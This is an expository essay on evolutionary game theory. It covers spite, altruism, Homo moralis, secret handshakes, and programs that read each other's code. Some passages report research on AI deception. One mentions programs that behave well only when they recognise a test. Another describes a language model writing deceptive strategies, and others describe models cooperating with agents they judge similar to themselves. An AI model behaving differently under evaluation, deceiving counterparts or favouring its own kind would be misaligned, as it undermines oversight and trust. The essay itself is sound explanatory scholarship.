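Agents that cared about the other's fitness as much as their own (α = 1) would reach full cooperation without any agreement. But a selfish mutant could easily exploit them by fishing more. The altruist would cut its effort from 3.33 to 2.86 in response, and the mutant would earn 18.4.

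### Substitutes and complements

Now let k be +1/2, so that each agent's effort raises the return on the other's, as it might in a team. Selfish agents choose an effort of 6.67 and have a fitness of 44.4. The stable weight is +1/3, at which everyone chooses an effort of 7.5 and has a fitness of 46.9. With full cooperation, effort would be 10 and fitness 50.

Altruism spreads here for the same reason that spite spreads in the lake. A mutant with a weight of +1/3 works harder than a selfish resident, and the resident responds by working harder too. The mutant then earns 44.6 instead of 44.4. The resident earns even more, 46.5, but again few residents meet a mutant. Altruists can therefore spread without meeting other altruists.

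Economists call efforts strategic substitutes if more effort by one side lowers the other's return to effort, and strategic complements if it raises that return. The second derivative of the fitness function, ∂²w/∂x∂y, is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. Alger and Weibull proved in 2012 that, for a wide class of games with visible preferences, a stable weight must be negative for substitutes, positive for complements and zero if neither side's effort affects the other's return. The result assumes that each pair of agents has only one equilibrium.

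This rule concerns how agents respond to each other, which is separate from whether they could gain by cooperating. They could gain in both the fishery and the team. When efforts are substitutes, selection can favour spite even if each agent's effort helps the other. If two neighbours maintain a shared ditch and each has less reason to dig when the other digs more, a neighbour known to be spiteful digs less, and the other makes up part of the difference.

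Alger and Weibull suggest that such differences may have shaped human preferences. Hunting large animals requires teamwork, so the hunters' efforts are complements. Gathering scarce berries is more like the fishery. Selection could therefore have sustained more altruism among big-game hunters than among gatherers. This is a prediction of the model, not a finding about actual populations.

Deliberate choice can have the same effect as selection. In Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's 1987 model, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each owner decides how to reward a manager. If the rival can see the contract, an owner gains by rewarding sales as well as profit, because the manager then produces more and the rival produces less. When both owners do this, each firm's profit is 28 per cent lower than if both managers had maximised profit.

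### Why visible selfishness is almost never stable

The fishery and the team are special cases of a broader result. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (*What to maximize if you must*, 2007) studied agents whose utility is their actual payoff plus some distortion, such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. They proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of the distortion helps the agent that has it. So if more successful agents multiply faster, the population will not converge to agents that maximise only their actual payoff.

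A selfish agent has already chosen its best action, so a small deviation directly lowers its payoff very little. But the deviation also changes what the opponent does, which usually affects the agent's payoff much more. In the fishery, an agent that raises its effort from 4 to 4.1 would lose only 0.01 if the opponent didn't react, and the opponent's reaction adds about 0.05. As the deviation gets smaller, the direct loss shrinks with its square, while the gain from the opponent's reaction shrinks only in proportion.

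The distortion could be altruism in one game and spite in another, and the theorem doesn't determine which. The "almost" is needed because in some games the opponent's action doesn't change in response, or the change makes no difference. With k = 0 in Alger's example, neither agent's effort affects the other, so selfishness is stable.

Heifetz and colleagues' proof covers games in which agents choose from a continuous range of actions. A similar result can occur in the Hawk-Dove game, which has only two actions. With the payoffs used earlier, two selfish agents each play hawk 40 per cent of the time and earn 1.2 on average. Suppose a mutant likes fighting so much that it always plays hawk, and everyone can see this. A selfish opponent then retreats, and the mutant wins the whole prize. Such mutants spread until they often meet each other and get hurt. The two types do equally well when about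 48 per cent of the population are these committed hawks, and both then earn about 0.62 on average. Alger and Weibull describe a stable mixture of this kind, which Banerjee and Weibull had found in 1995 in a model with only three types: selfish agents, committed hawks and committed doves.

Agents that can see each other's goals may fight more than agents that can't. The selfish agents behave sensibly throughout, and the fighters exploit this.

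### Caring about others without kinship

Visible preferences can also produce a kind of concern for others that depends on how the other behaves. Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues (2009), in *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*, modelled two unrelated animals that adjust their behaviour to each other until it settles down. Selection then acts on the motives behind the behaviour. In their example, an animal that contributes x and receives y has the fitness

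w(x, y) = √y − x².

In Akçay and colleagues' model, each animal maximises its own fitness multiplied by its partner's fitness raised to the power β. An animal is selfish if β is zero and cares equally about both animals' fitness if β is one. Contributing only lowers the contributor's own fitness, so a selfish animal gives nothing, whatever its partner does.

With this utility function, an animal gives more when its partner gives more. Receiving leaves the animal better off, so a further contribution matters less to it, while giving leaves its partner worse off and more in need of help. An animal that gives a little more therefore gets a little more back. The stable value of β is about 0.32. Each animal then contributes about 0.19 and has a fitness of about 0.40, compared with zero if both are selfish and 0.47 if both cooperate fully. A selfish mutant in this population would give nothing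 and so would receive nothing.

In the same example, a mutant that contributes in a completely selfish population gets nothing in return, because nobody there responds to it. The mechanism can therefore strengthen an existing weak concern for others, but in this game it cannot create one from nothing.

The complementarity here comes from the utility function. The fitness function has none, because neither animal's contribution changes the cost or benefit of the other's. The rule about substitutes and complements therefore depends on the kind of preferences agents can have, as well as on the game. Alger reports that Akçay and colleagues also derived a general result, consistent with the earlier one, that the stable level of effort is higher than among selfish agents when efforts are complements in terms of fitness.

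Biologists have modelled a related process that they call negotiation. In these models, which began with McNamara, Gasson and Houston in 1999, each animal has a fixed rule for adjusting its effort to its partner's last move, and the two keep adjusting until neither changes. Alger shows that an altruistic or spiteful agent in the fishery game behaves exactly like an animal with such a rule. The animals make no offers and reach no agreement, and both can end up worse off than if both were selfish, as happens in the fishery game.

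### When utility functions are hidden

If agents cannot see each other's utility functions, a resident of the fishery can't tell when it has met a spiteful mutant, so it expects another selfish agent and keeps its effort at 4. The mutant chooses 4.5, earns 15.75 instead of 16, and dies out.

When mutants are rare, residents behave as if they only ever met other residents, so a mutant cannot change the action it faces. If the residents are selfish, their action already earns the most against itself, and a mutant that behaves differently can at best do equally well. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) showed that selfish preferences are stable in a large set of games of this kind if the population is big enough. Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion about behaviour, that when preferences are hidden, stable populations end up in outcomes that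 are Nash equilibria in terms of fitness.

These results are compatible with some other preferences, because selection removes only behaviour that differs from selfish behaviour. A mutant that likes a certain action for its own sake does just as well as a selfish agent if everyone takes that action anyway.

Hiding preferences raises everyone's fitness from 15.6 to 16 in the fishery but lowers fitness from 46.9 to 44.4 in the team. Transparency about goals is therefore not always good for cooperation, because it lets agents commit to aggression as well as to generosity.

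Real agents usually know something about each other's preferences, but not everything. Heifetz and colleagues analysed an example in which each agent gets only a noisy signal of the other's preferences, and found that the population still did not converge to selfishness. They could not prove this in general, because games with uncertain information often have many equilibria that lie close together.

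Deception is a harder problem. If a reputation for spite is an advantage, a selfish agent does even better by faking one. A selfish agent that convinced its opponent it had a weight of −1/2 would face an effort of 3.87, respond with 4.03 and earn 16.26, while a truly spiteful agent earns 16.02. Fakes would therefore spread, and opponents would have less and less reason to believe what they saw. Alger and Weibull mention anger and blushing as signals that may be hard to fake, but note that deception is common in nature. The results for visible preferences hold only as long as agents can reliably check what others want.

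### Relatedness and Homo moralis

So far we have assumed that a rare mutant almost never meets another mutant. They meet more often if offspring stay near their parents, people copy their neighbours, or relatives often deal with each other. Let r be the probability that a mutant meets another mutant when mutants are very rare, which is called the relatedness, or assortment, of the population. It is zero if agents meet at random and 1/2 in interactions between siblings.

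Relatedness can favour restraint even when preferences are hidden. In the earlier selfish fishery, with r = 1/2, a mutant that puts in an effort of 3.6 earns only 15.84 against a selfish resident, but 16.56 against another mutant. Its average of 16.2 exceeds the residents' 16, so it spreads.

To find out what is stable, suppose that residents use a strategy x and mutants use z. A rare mutant's expected fitness is

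(1 − r)·w(z, x) + r·w(z, z).

The first term covers a mutant's meetings with residents, and the second covers its meetings with other mutants. Residents almost always meet other residents and earn w(x, x). No mutant can do better than this if z = x maximises the expression, meaning that residents already do what would be best for a mutant trying to invade them.

An agent will choose such a strategy if it has the right utility function. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, identified it as

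u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x).

They call an agent with this utility function Homo moralis, and κ its degree of morality. The first term is the agent's actual fitness. The second is what its fitness would be if the other agent acted the same way, which resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act as one does. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while an agent with κ = 1 considers only what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

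When preferences are hidden, Homo moralis with a degree of morality equal to r is stable against every type that behaves differently, and those types are open to invasion. The proof allows mutants with any continuous utility function, so unlike the results about α, it doesn't depend on choosing a particular family of utility functions. Selfishness is the special case where r = 0. In this sense, selection produces partly moral agents without selection between groups and without agents trying to help their group.

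In the fishery, Homo moralis with κ = 1/2 behaves just like an altruist with α = 1/2, but the two differ in other games, such as the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who both go for a stag get 3 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 either way, and one who goes for a stag alone gets nothing. Suppose everyone hunts hares. An altruist has no reason to switch, because it would lose 1 without helping its partner. Homo moralis with κ = 1/2 does switch, because it gives half the weight to the case where both hunt stags, so its utility from the stag is 1.5, compared with 1 from the hare.

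A population that never makes deals can be stuck in the same way as the hare hunters. In the earlier game, two deal-makers earn 2 each, but deal-making could not get started if an unanswered offer lowered the payoff from 1 to 0.9. With relatedness r, a rare deal-maker earns 0.9(1 − r) + 2r, which is more than 1 once r is above about 9 per cent, so a modest tendency for deal-makers to meet each other is enough to get deal-making started.

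Morality of this kind makes no difference in a zero-sum game, so relatedness leads to cooperation only where there is something to gain from cooperating. If both sides use the same strategy in a symmetric game with a fixed total, each expects half the total, whatever the strategy is. The second term in the utility function is then the same for every choice, so any Homo moralis with κ below 1 plays as a selfish agent would.

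If preferences are visible as well, the commitment effect comes back. Alger and Weibull's earlier work showed that the stable weight on the other's fitness is then below r for substitutes and above r for complements. With r = 1/2, the stable weight works out at about +0.23 in the fishery and +0.77 in the team. In the fishery, the weight changes from spite to altruism when r passes 1/4. The resulting fitness in each case is:

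| | Fishery (k = −1/2) | Team (k = +1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible preferences, r = 0 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Hidden preferences, r = 0 | 16.0 | 44.4 |
| Visible preferences, r = 1/2 | 16.3 | 49.5 |
| Hidden preferences, r = 1/2 | 16.5 | 48.0 |
| Full cooperation | 16.7 | 50.0 |

Selection might lead a population away from a stable type if the population starts somewhere else. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, studied this in populations divided into small groups with migration between them. With hidden preferences, they found that small mutations lead to a degree of morality equal to relatedness, as long as an agent's behaviour has little effect on how related it is to its neighbours and efforts are not too strongly complementary. They found no equally simple conditions for visible preferences.

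### What the models assume

All these results assume that agents reach a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. The spiteful mutant in the fishery benefits only if its opponent understands what the mutant wants, predicts its effort and cuts back. Against an opponent that is slow to learn, or that refuses on principle to back off, spite would leave the mutant worse off.

The results for visible preferences also depend on which utility functions the model allows. Helmut Bester and Güth, who introduced the weight α in 1998, considered only selfish and altruistic agents, so they reported that selfishness was stable for substitutes. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov then allowed negative weights and found spite. If any visible utility function is possible, only populations that reach an efficient outcome can be stable. Spite is therefore partly a result of using a single number to describe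 each agent's preferences. The models also leave out the effort of learning and using a more complicated decision rule, which *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* takes into account.

In the fishery, selection favours a visible commitment to fish more, which need not come from spite. The best possible mutant in a selfish population has a weight of about −0.27 and earns 16.07. A selfish agent that overestimated m by about 5 per cent would choose the same effort and earn the same, if its opponent knew about the mistake. So would an agent that enjoyed fishing. This tough behaviour appears as spite in the model because spite is the only form of toughness the model allows.

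Most of the models also consider one game at a time, but an agent may have to use the same utility function in many games. If agents played the fishery game and the team game equally often, with the same weight in both, the stable weight would be about +0.15. It would be altruistic because changing the weight affects effort more in the team game. An agent that could recognise which game it was in would do better with a different weight for each.

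Finally, agents in these models cannot choose whom they meet. If they could, whether avoiding spiteful agents would hurt them would depend on the game. An agent working alone earns 25 in either game. A team member that others avoid loses heavily, since it would have earned 44.4 even with selfish partners. A fisher left alone has the whole lake and earns more than it could with any partner, so avoiding spiteful fishers would reward them.

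## Agents that recognise one another or read each other's code

When agents can see each other's preferences, selection can leave them all worse off than selfish agents would be, as happened with the spiteful fishers. A rare type can invade such a population by acting like the residents when it meets them and cooperating only with its own kind. The strongest formal argument that selection leads to cooperation builds on this idea, but it depends on agents being able to recognise their own kind reliably and using few resources.

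### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson described the mechanism in 1990, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. It is easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The fitness payoffs to the agent on the left are:

| | the other cooperates | the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
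| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does. If agents meet at random, play once and cannot tell each other apart, selection leads to a population of defectors who earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if they all cooperated.

Suppose a mutant appears with a visible mark that doesn't reduce its payoff. It cooperates with anyone who has the mark and defects against everyone else. If such mutants make up a share s of the population, each earns 1 against residents and 3 against other mutants, or 1 + 2s on average. Residents always earn 1, so the mutants do better however rare they are. The mutants lose nothing when they meet a resident, whereas the deal-makers discussed earlier lost 0.1 whenever an offer went unanswered, so they could not begin to spread without relatedness.

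The cooperation does not last, because the mark can be faked. In a population with 99 per cent handshakers and 1 per cent fakers, who have the mark but always defect, a faker earns 4.96 on average and a handshaker 2.97. Fakers take over, the mark no longer identifies cooperators and everyone earns 1 again, until a mutant with a new mark restarts the process. Robson concluded that agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can reach the better outcome only temporarily. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, found that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even if signalling lowers an agent's payoff and mutations are extremely rare.

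In other games, such as the Stag Hunt, agents gain nothing by faking. Handshakers could hunt hares with strangers and stags with each other. A faker who showed the mark and then hunted a hare would earn 1 instead of 3, so stag hunting is permanent once it has spread. The handshake therefore lets a population move from a bad equilibrium to a better one, but it does not by itself protect an outcome that each agent would gain by abandoning.

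*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) mentions two obstacles, noticed by economists in the early 1990s, that can make even the first step fail. The residents may already use every available signal, leaving none for the mutants, or they may react to an unfamiliar signal in a way that pushes the mutants' payoff below the residents'.

### When any preference is possible

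The earlier results about spite and altruism allowed only one kind of preference, a weight on the other agent's fitness. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible utility function. They proved that if agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would make both agents better off if they both used it.

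The proof uses a mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes. Every action is therefore a best choice for it, so it can copy the residents when it meets them and play efficiently with other mutants. The spiteful population in the fishery is not stable against this mutant, which earns the same 15.6 as the residents when it meets them and 16.7 when it meets another mutant.

A cooperative population must also keep out selfish agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that care only about not being cheated can do this. Such an agent has a utility of 0 if it cooperates while the other defects, and 1 otherwise. Two of them are content to cooperate with each other, but either would defect against an opponent that had any chance of defecting. A selfish mutant among them earns a payoff of 1 while they earn 3, because they can see that it is selfish and defect against it. These agents can also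 invade a population of defectors, so they are handshakers whose mark is their utility function.

Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are completely hidden, any outcome in which each agent would lose fitness by changing its own choice (a strict equilibrium) is stable. Such outcomes include mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and hare hunting in the Stag Hunt.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how the information is incomplete. If agents rarely see each other's preferences but see them perfectly when they do, stag hunters can hunt hares unless they are certain that they have met their own kind. They then lose nothing in other encounters and can still invade. But if signals are almost uninformative, an agent that sees a signal suggesting it has met another stag hunter has still most likely met a resident. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*,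 proved that all strict equilibria are stable in that case, however often agents receive the signals.

### Agents that submit programs

Computer programs could reveal their intentions in a way that animals cannot, by letting other programs read their code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's code and chooses an action. The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

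Two players who submit CliqueBot earn 3 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, even though the agents play only once. A program cannot exploit CliqueBot by pretending to be a copy, because any program that would defect against CliqueBot has different code.

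CliqueBot is brittle because it fails to recognise a copy of itself if even one variable has been renamed. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues designed agents that instead look for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with limited resources called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

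When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each program seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this. It says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument, leaving aside the limit on proof length, is as follows:

- Take the statement that both programs cooperate.
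- If a proof of this statement existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
- The proof system can establish this by examining the code.
- By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find the proof and do so.

Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that this also works for searches of limited length, if the limit is high enough.

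Two CupodBots both defect, even though each cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This follows from the same reasoning with the two actions exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues also worked out that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and earns 5, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two must take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects.

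### Bad equilibria that survive

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If one program always defects, whatever it reads, the other can do no better than to defect too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result, known as a folk theorem, that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure for itself.

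Some of these payoffs are very unequal. Suppose one program cooperates 40 per cent of the time and the other always cooperates, and each defects if the other's code is not what it expects. The first player earns 4.2 and the second earns 1.2. Neither gains by switching to another program, which would earn at most 1. Both prefer this arrangement to mutual defection, so they have reached an agreement, but nothing in the theory favours it over an equal split or the same arrangement with the roles swapped.

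Selection removes some bad equilibria. DupocBot can invade a population that always defects, because it defects against the defectors and cooperates with copies of itself. Duclaux and colleagues simulated the replicator equation for eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Starting from random mixtures, every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In most runs, DupocBot shared the population with two programs that cooperate more readily, which earned just as much when no exploiters were present.

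None of the eight programs punishes code merely for being unfamiliar, but a program could do so by tossing a coin to decide whether to cooperate with identical code and defecting against all other code. In a population of such programs, each earns an average of 2.25, less than the 3 available from full cooperation. But any mutant earns at most 1 against them, so it cannot spread while it is rare. The theorem of Dekel and colleagues does not cover this case, because their agents care only about the outcome of the game and cannot penalise an opponent for being different.

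Incomplete access to code can also undo cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency does not change the pure equilibrium outcomes if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, such as one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. In their simulations, they measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs needed 80 per cent confidence to cooperate and signals were based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47 per cent transparency, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 48 per cent. Programs that needed certainty required complete transparency to cooperate.

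### Language models as readers

Proofs about arbitrary programs are rarely practical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best entries in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code ignored the code and played at random. Language models offer another way to assess an opponent, using judgement instead of proof.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled.

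Honest mistakes at that rate would not destroy cooperation in the one-shot game. Suppose all agents cooperate when they judge the opponent to be a cooperator, and each judgement is independently wrong 12 per cent of the time. These agents then earn about 2.87 on average, while a defector among them earns 1.48. But a defector's code can also be written to mislead, and the defector would earn more than the other agents if it fooled them more than about 47 per cent of the time.

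Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs with one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where useful. The programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, after which the model saw the opponent's code and could rewrite its own. When the researchers applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game, in which agents collected coins on a grid, those told only to maximise their payoff took over whatever the starting mixture. These results are limited evidence about the effect of reading code, because the agents could also retaliate within the ten rounds, and their programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code after the first exchange.

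Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all. A language model decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. In a round-robin tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it, and the strategy that always took the money came last. Paraphrasing defeats CliqueBot but not this kind of recognition, although the language model can misjudge a strategy.

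Agents may have information only about how similar they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and stopped cooperating above that. The models' reasoning was mostly that a similar agent would probably make the same choice, so cooperating served their own interests.

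Two of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also responded to scores based on random noise. A model that relies on such a score is as easy to exploit as a handshaker that relies on a mark, because an opponent with a high score can still defect and earn 5.

### When deception evolves too

The theorem about efficiency assumes that agents can see each other's preferences, but selection should also favour agents that hide or fake them. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each agent inherits a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, which evolve together. Higher levels of sophistication carry a larger fitness penalty. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sometimes deceives the other. It then sees its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what it will do. In all other meetings, both agents see each other's preferences.

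They found that stable populations still play efficiently in every meeting, except in games where payoffs coincide in special ways. No resident can deceive the most sophisticated agents. If those agents played inefficiently with each other, an equally sophisticated mutant could copy their behaviour towards everyone else, play efficiently with its own kind and spread. A similar argument applies at lower levels of sophistication, because agents of the same level never deceive each other.

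Under mild additional conditions, however, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest ratio, across all higher levels, of a level's cost to the probability that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating a cooperator gains 2. Suppose there is only one higher level, which reduces an agent's payoff by 0.5. If agents at that level deceive opponents a fifth of the time, the effective cost is 2.5 and cooperation is stable, because a deceiver gives up 0.5 for an average gain of 0.4. If they deceive opponents half of the time, the effective cost is 1 and deceivers invade. No population is then stable, since handshakers can invade defectors and deceivers can invade cooperators.

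The efficiency result depends heavily on the assumption that equally sophisticated agents cannot deceive each other. If the best deceivers could also fool one another, mutants at the highest level of sophistication could not rely on their handshake. Zero-sum games are among the exceptions, because every outcome has the same total payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin found a stable population in which several levels of sophistication coexist. The more sophisticated agents beat the less sophisticated ones, but the fitness they lose by being more sophisticated cancels out the gain.

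### What recognition costs

Even honest recognition uses resources. Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton study this in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. They first extend the earlier models of altruism and spite to include agents that always take the same action, and so never back off from a spiteful opponent.

This undermines the earlier claim that only one weight on the other agent's fitness is stable. A population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action is now neutrally stable, and so is a population with the altruistic or spiteful weight found before. Neither is an ESS, because agents that behave the same way for different reasons can drift in.

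Next, they suppose that working out a response to each opponent gives an agent a slightly lower payoff than always taking the same action. In a single game, even a tiny reduction means the only stable strategy is to always play the selfish equilibrium action. When every agent faces the same opponent behaviour, one that calculates its response chooses the same action as the others but ends up with a lower payoff.

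The same loss of payoff can stop the secret handshake from spreading. If recognising its own kind lowers a mutant's payoff by 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 0.9 + 2s on average, where s is the mutants' share of the population. This is less than the residents' 1 until s exceeds 5 per cent, so a very rare mutant dies out. The obstacle is weak if the loss is small or mutants tend to meet each other. With a loss of 0.001, mutants can spread once they exceed 0.05 per cent of the population. Even with a loss of 0.1, a relatedness above 5 per cent lets a single mutant's descendants spread.

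Agents that play many games also face a cost for learning a separate action for each one. In simulations with two games, altruism or spite returned when this cost was high enough, since one utility function could guide behaviour in both. As with the fishery and the team, an even mix of games in which effort harms or helps the other agent led to mild altruism. When 90 per cent of the games were harmful, the population's total payoff was almost the lowest observed. For altruism or spite to return, the cost of each extra action had to be more than a hundred times the fixed cost of calculating responses, which the paper acknowledges may look unrealistic. It argues that a general ability to reason may be a small one-off cost, while learning when to use each habit is a recurring one. It only conjectures that the handshake would also fail across many games.

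### Choosing partners

In all these models, agents have to play whomever they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) instead lets two agents leave their current partners and pair with each other if both prefer to. Partners can also agree on a plan, such as taking turns or tossing a coin for the better role, but only if each wants to follow it when the time comes.

Purely selfish agents can do badly because two of them may be unable to sustain an efficient plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can only defect and earn 1 each. Agents that care only about the total payoff can also do badly, because they will accept a plan that gives almost everything to their partner if it maximises the total.

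Wang and Wu identify two types that never earn less on average than a competing type when preferences are visible, whatever each type's share of the population. The first, which they call "morally constrained selfish", cares about its own payoff but gets no utility from an inefficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents can cooperate. If either earned less than 3 with its current partner, it could leave and find another agent of its own type in the same position. Since no pair can earn more than 6 in total, a type that averages at least 3 cannot earn less on average than its competitor. These agents resemble negotiators because they insist on a deal that wastes nothing and leave if their share is too small.

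The other type, "parochial efficient", gets utility only from interacting with its own type, and in those interactions it wants the highest total payoff for the pair. The type as a whole loses nothing if the partners split that total unequally, because both belong to it.

Only the parochial type keeps its guarantee when preferences are hidden. A morally constrained agent that leaves its partner risks ending up with a different type that behaves badly. This risk cannot deter a parochial agent, which gets no utility from other types. Agents then sort themselves by whatever labels they can see, and this sorting makes the labels informative.

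The model assumes that suitable partners can find each other without any effort or delay. It also requires that staying alone is worse than any partnership, so it does not cover the fishery, where agents do best working alone.

### Cooperation inside, hostility outside

Researchers use "parochialism" to mean either favouring one's own group or being hostile to others. Wang and Wu's parochial agents favour their own group but are indifferent to outsiders. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a handshaker cooperates with its own kind and defects against everyone else.

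Suppose two clans of handshakers use different marks, and one makes up 60 per cent of the population and the other 40. Members of the larger clan earn 2.2 on average and those of the smaller earn 1.8, so the larger clan grows until the smaller one disappears, even though everyone would earn 3 if the clans cooperated. A mutant with both marks could prevent this, because both clans would cooperate with it. If members recognise their own clan by exact code, as CliqueBot does, no such mutant is possible, because one program cannot be identical to two different ones.

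A group can also turn against agents that pose no threat to it. In Glass's tournament, a strategy called "Cooperation coalition" finished just behind the winner. It took everything from those who always shared, and from others whose generosity it judged to support exploiters. Taking from unconditional sharers can be useful under selection, because they can otherwise spread by drift while no exploiters are around, as mice can among retaliators, and leave the population open to attack. Another strategy, "Chivalry", protected the same unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who would take from them. Both strategies support cooperation, but when they met, each took everything from the other.

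## Selection on relative success in small populations and contests

The strongest formal argument that selection favours zero-sum competition comes from small populations, where an agent can gain from harming a rival even if nobody sees its preferences or reacts to them. In a large population, harming one rival barely changes an agent's share, because each rival is a tiny part of the competition. Spite spread in Alger's fishery only because opponents could see it and backed off.

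### Beating the average

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the ESS to finite populations. If N agents all play a game together and one of them is a mutant, every resident has the mutant among its opponents. The mutant spreads if it earns more than the residents, either by raising its own payoff or by lowering theirs. A strategy is stable if no mutant can earn more than the residents who play it.

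At a stable point, agents therefore behave as if each maximised its relative payoff, which is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others:

rᵢ = πᵢ − (sum of the others' payoffs)/(N − 1).

*Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) shows that these relative payoffs always add up to zero. Each agent's payoff is added once, in its own relative payoff, and the other N − 1 agents each subtract 1/(N − 1) of it from theirs. Two agents with payoffs u₁ and u₂ have relative payoffs of u₁ − u₂ and u₂ − u₁. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) points out that using relative payoffs turns any two-person game into a zero-sum game, which leaves the agents nothing to negotiate about.

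Maximising relative payoff means putting a weight of −1/(N − 1) on each other agent's fitness. The weight is −1 with two agents and about −0.01 with a hundred. If the two fishers in the earlier example are the whole population, each chooses an effort of 5, as if it had the lake to itself, and earns 12.5 instead of the 16 that each would earn if both were selfish. In the team game, where each agent's effort makes the other's more productive, agents maximising relative payoff also choose an effort of 5, and each earns 37.5 instead of 44.4. In both games, the interaction benefits or harms the two agents equally, so its effect cancels out of the difference between their payoffs.

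Deals become possible again once there is a third agent. A deal that gives an agent g and its partner h raises the agent's relative payoff if g is greater than h/(N − 1). Two agents on their own cannot both meet this condition, because each would have to gain more than the other. With three agents, a deal that gives two of them 2 each raises both their relative payoffs by 1, just as the earlier deal between A and B raised both their shares at C's expense.

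### When harming a rival pays

Suppose an agent in a population of N can give up 1 to make one rival lose 3. The average payoff of the others falls by 3/(N − 1), so the attacker's payoff relative to that average changes by 3/(N − 1) − 1. This is a gain of 2 with two agents and 0.5 with three, no change with four, and a loss with five or more. In general, giving up c to make a rival lose b raises the attacker's relative payoff only if N is less than b/c + 1, a condition that Smead and Forber (2019) give in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*.

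This calculation assumes that the victim does not retaliate. If it retaliates in the same way, both fighters lose 4. With two agents, they are equal again, so the attacker gains no advantage. With three agents, the bystander loses nothing, and each fighter's payoff is now 2 below the average of the other two. Even without retaliation, the bystander does best, because the attacker still loses 1.

Spite can also take the form of refusing to help. A refusal does more harm when agents can help one another more. If refusing reduces a rival's payoff by 6 instead of 3, it is advantageous in populations of up to six agents instead of three. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) examines how larger benefits from helpful behaviour make spite more likely to evolve.

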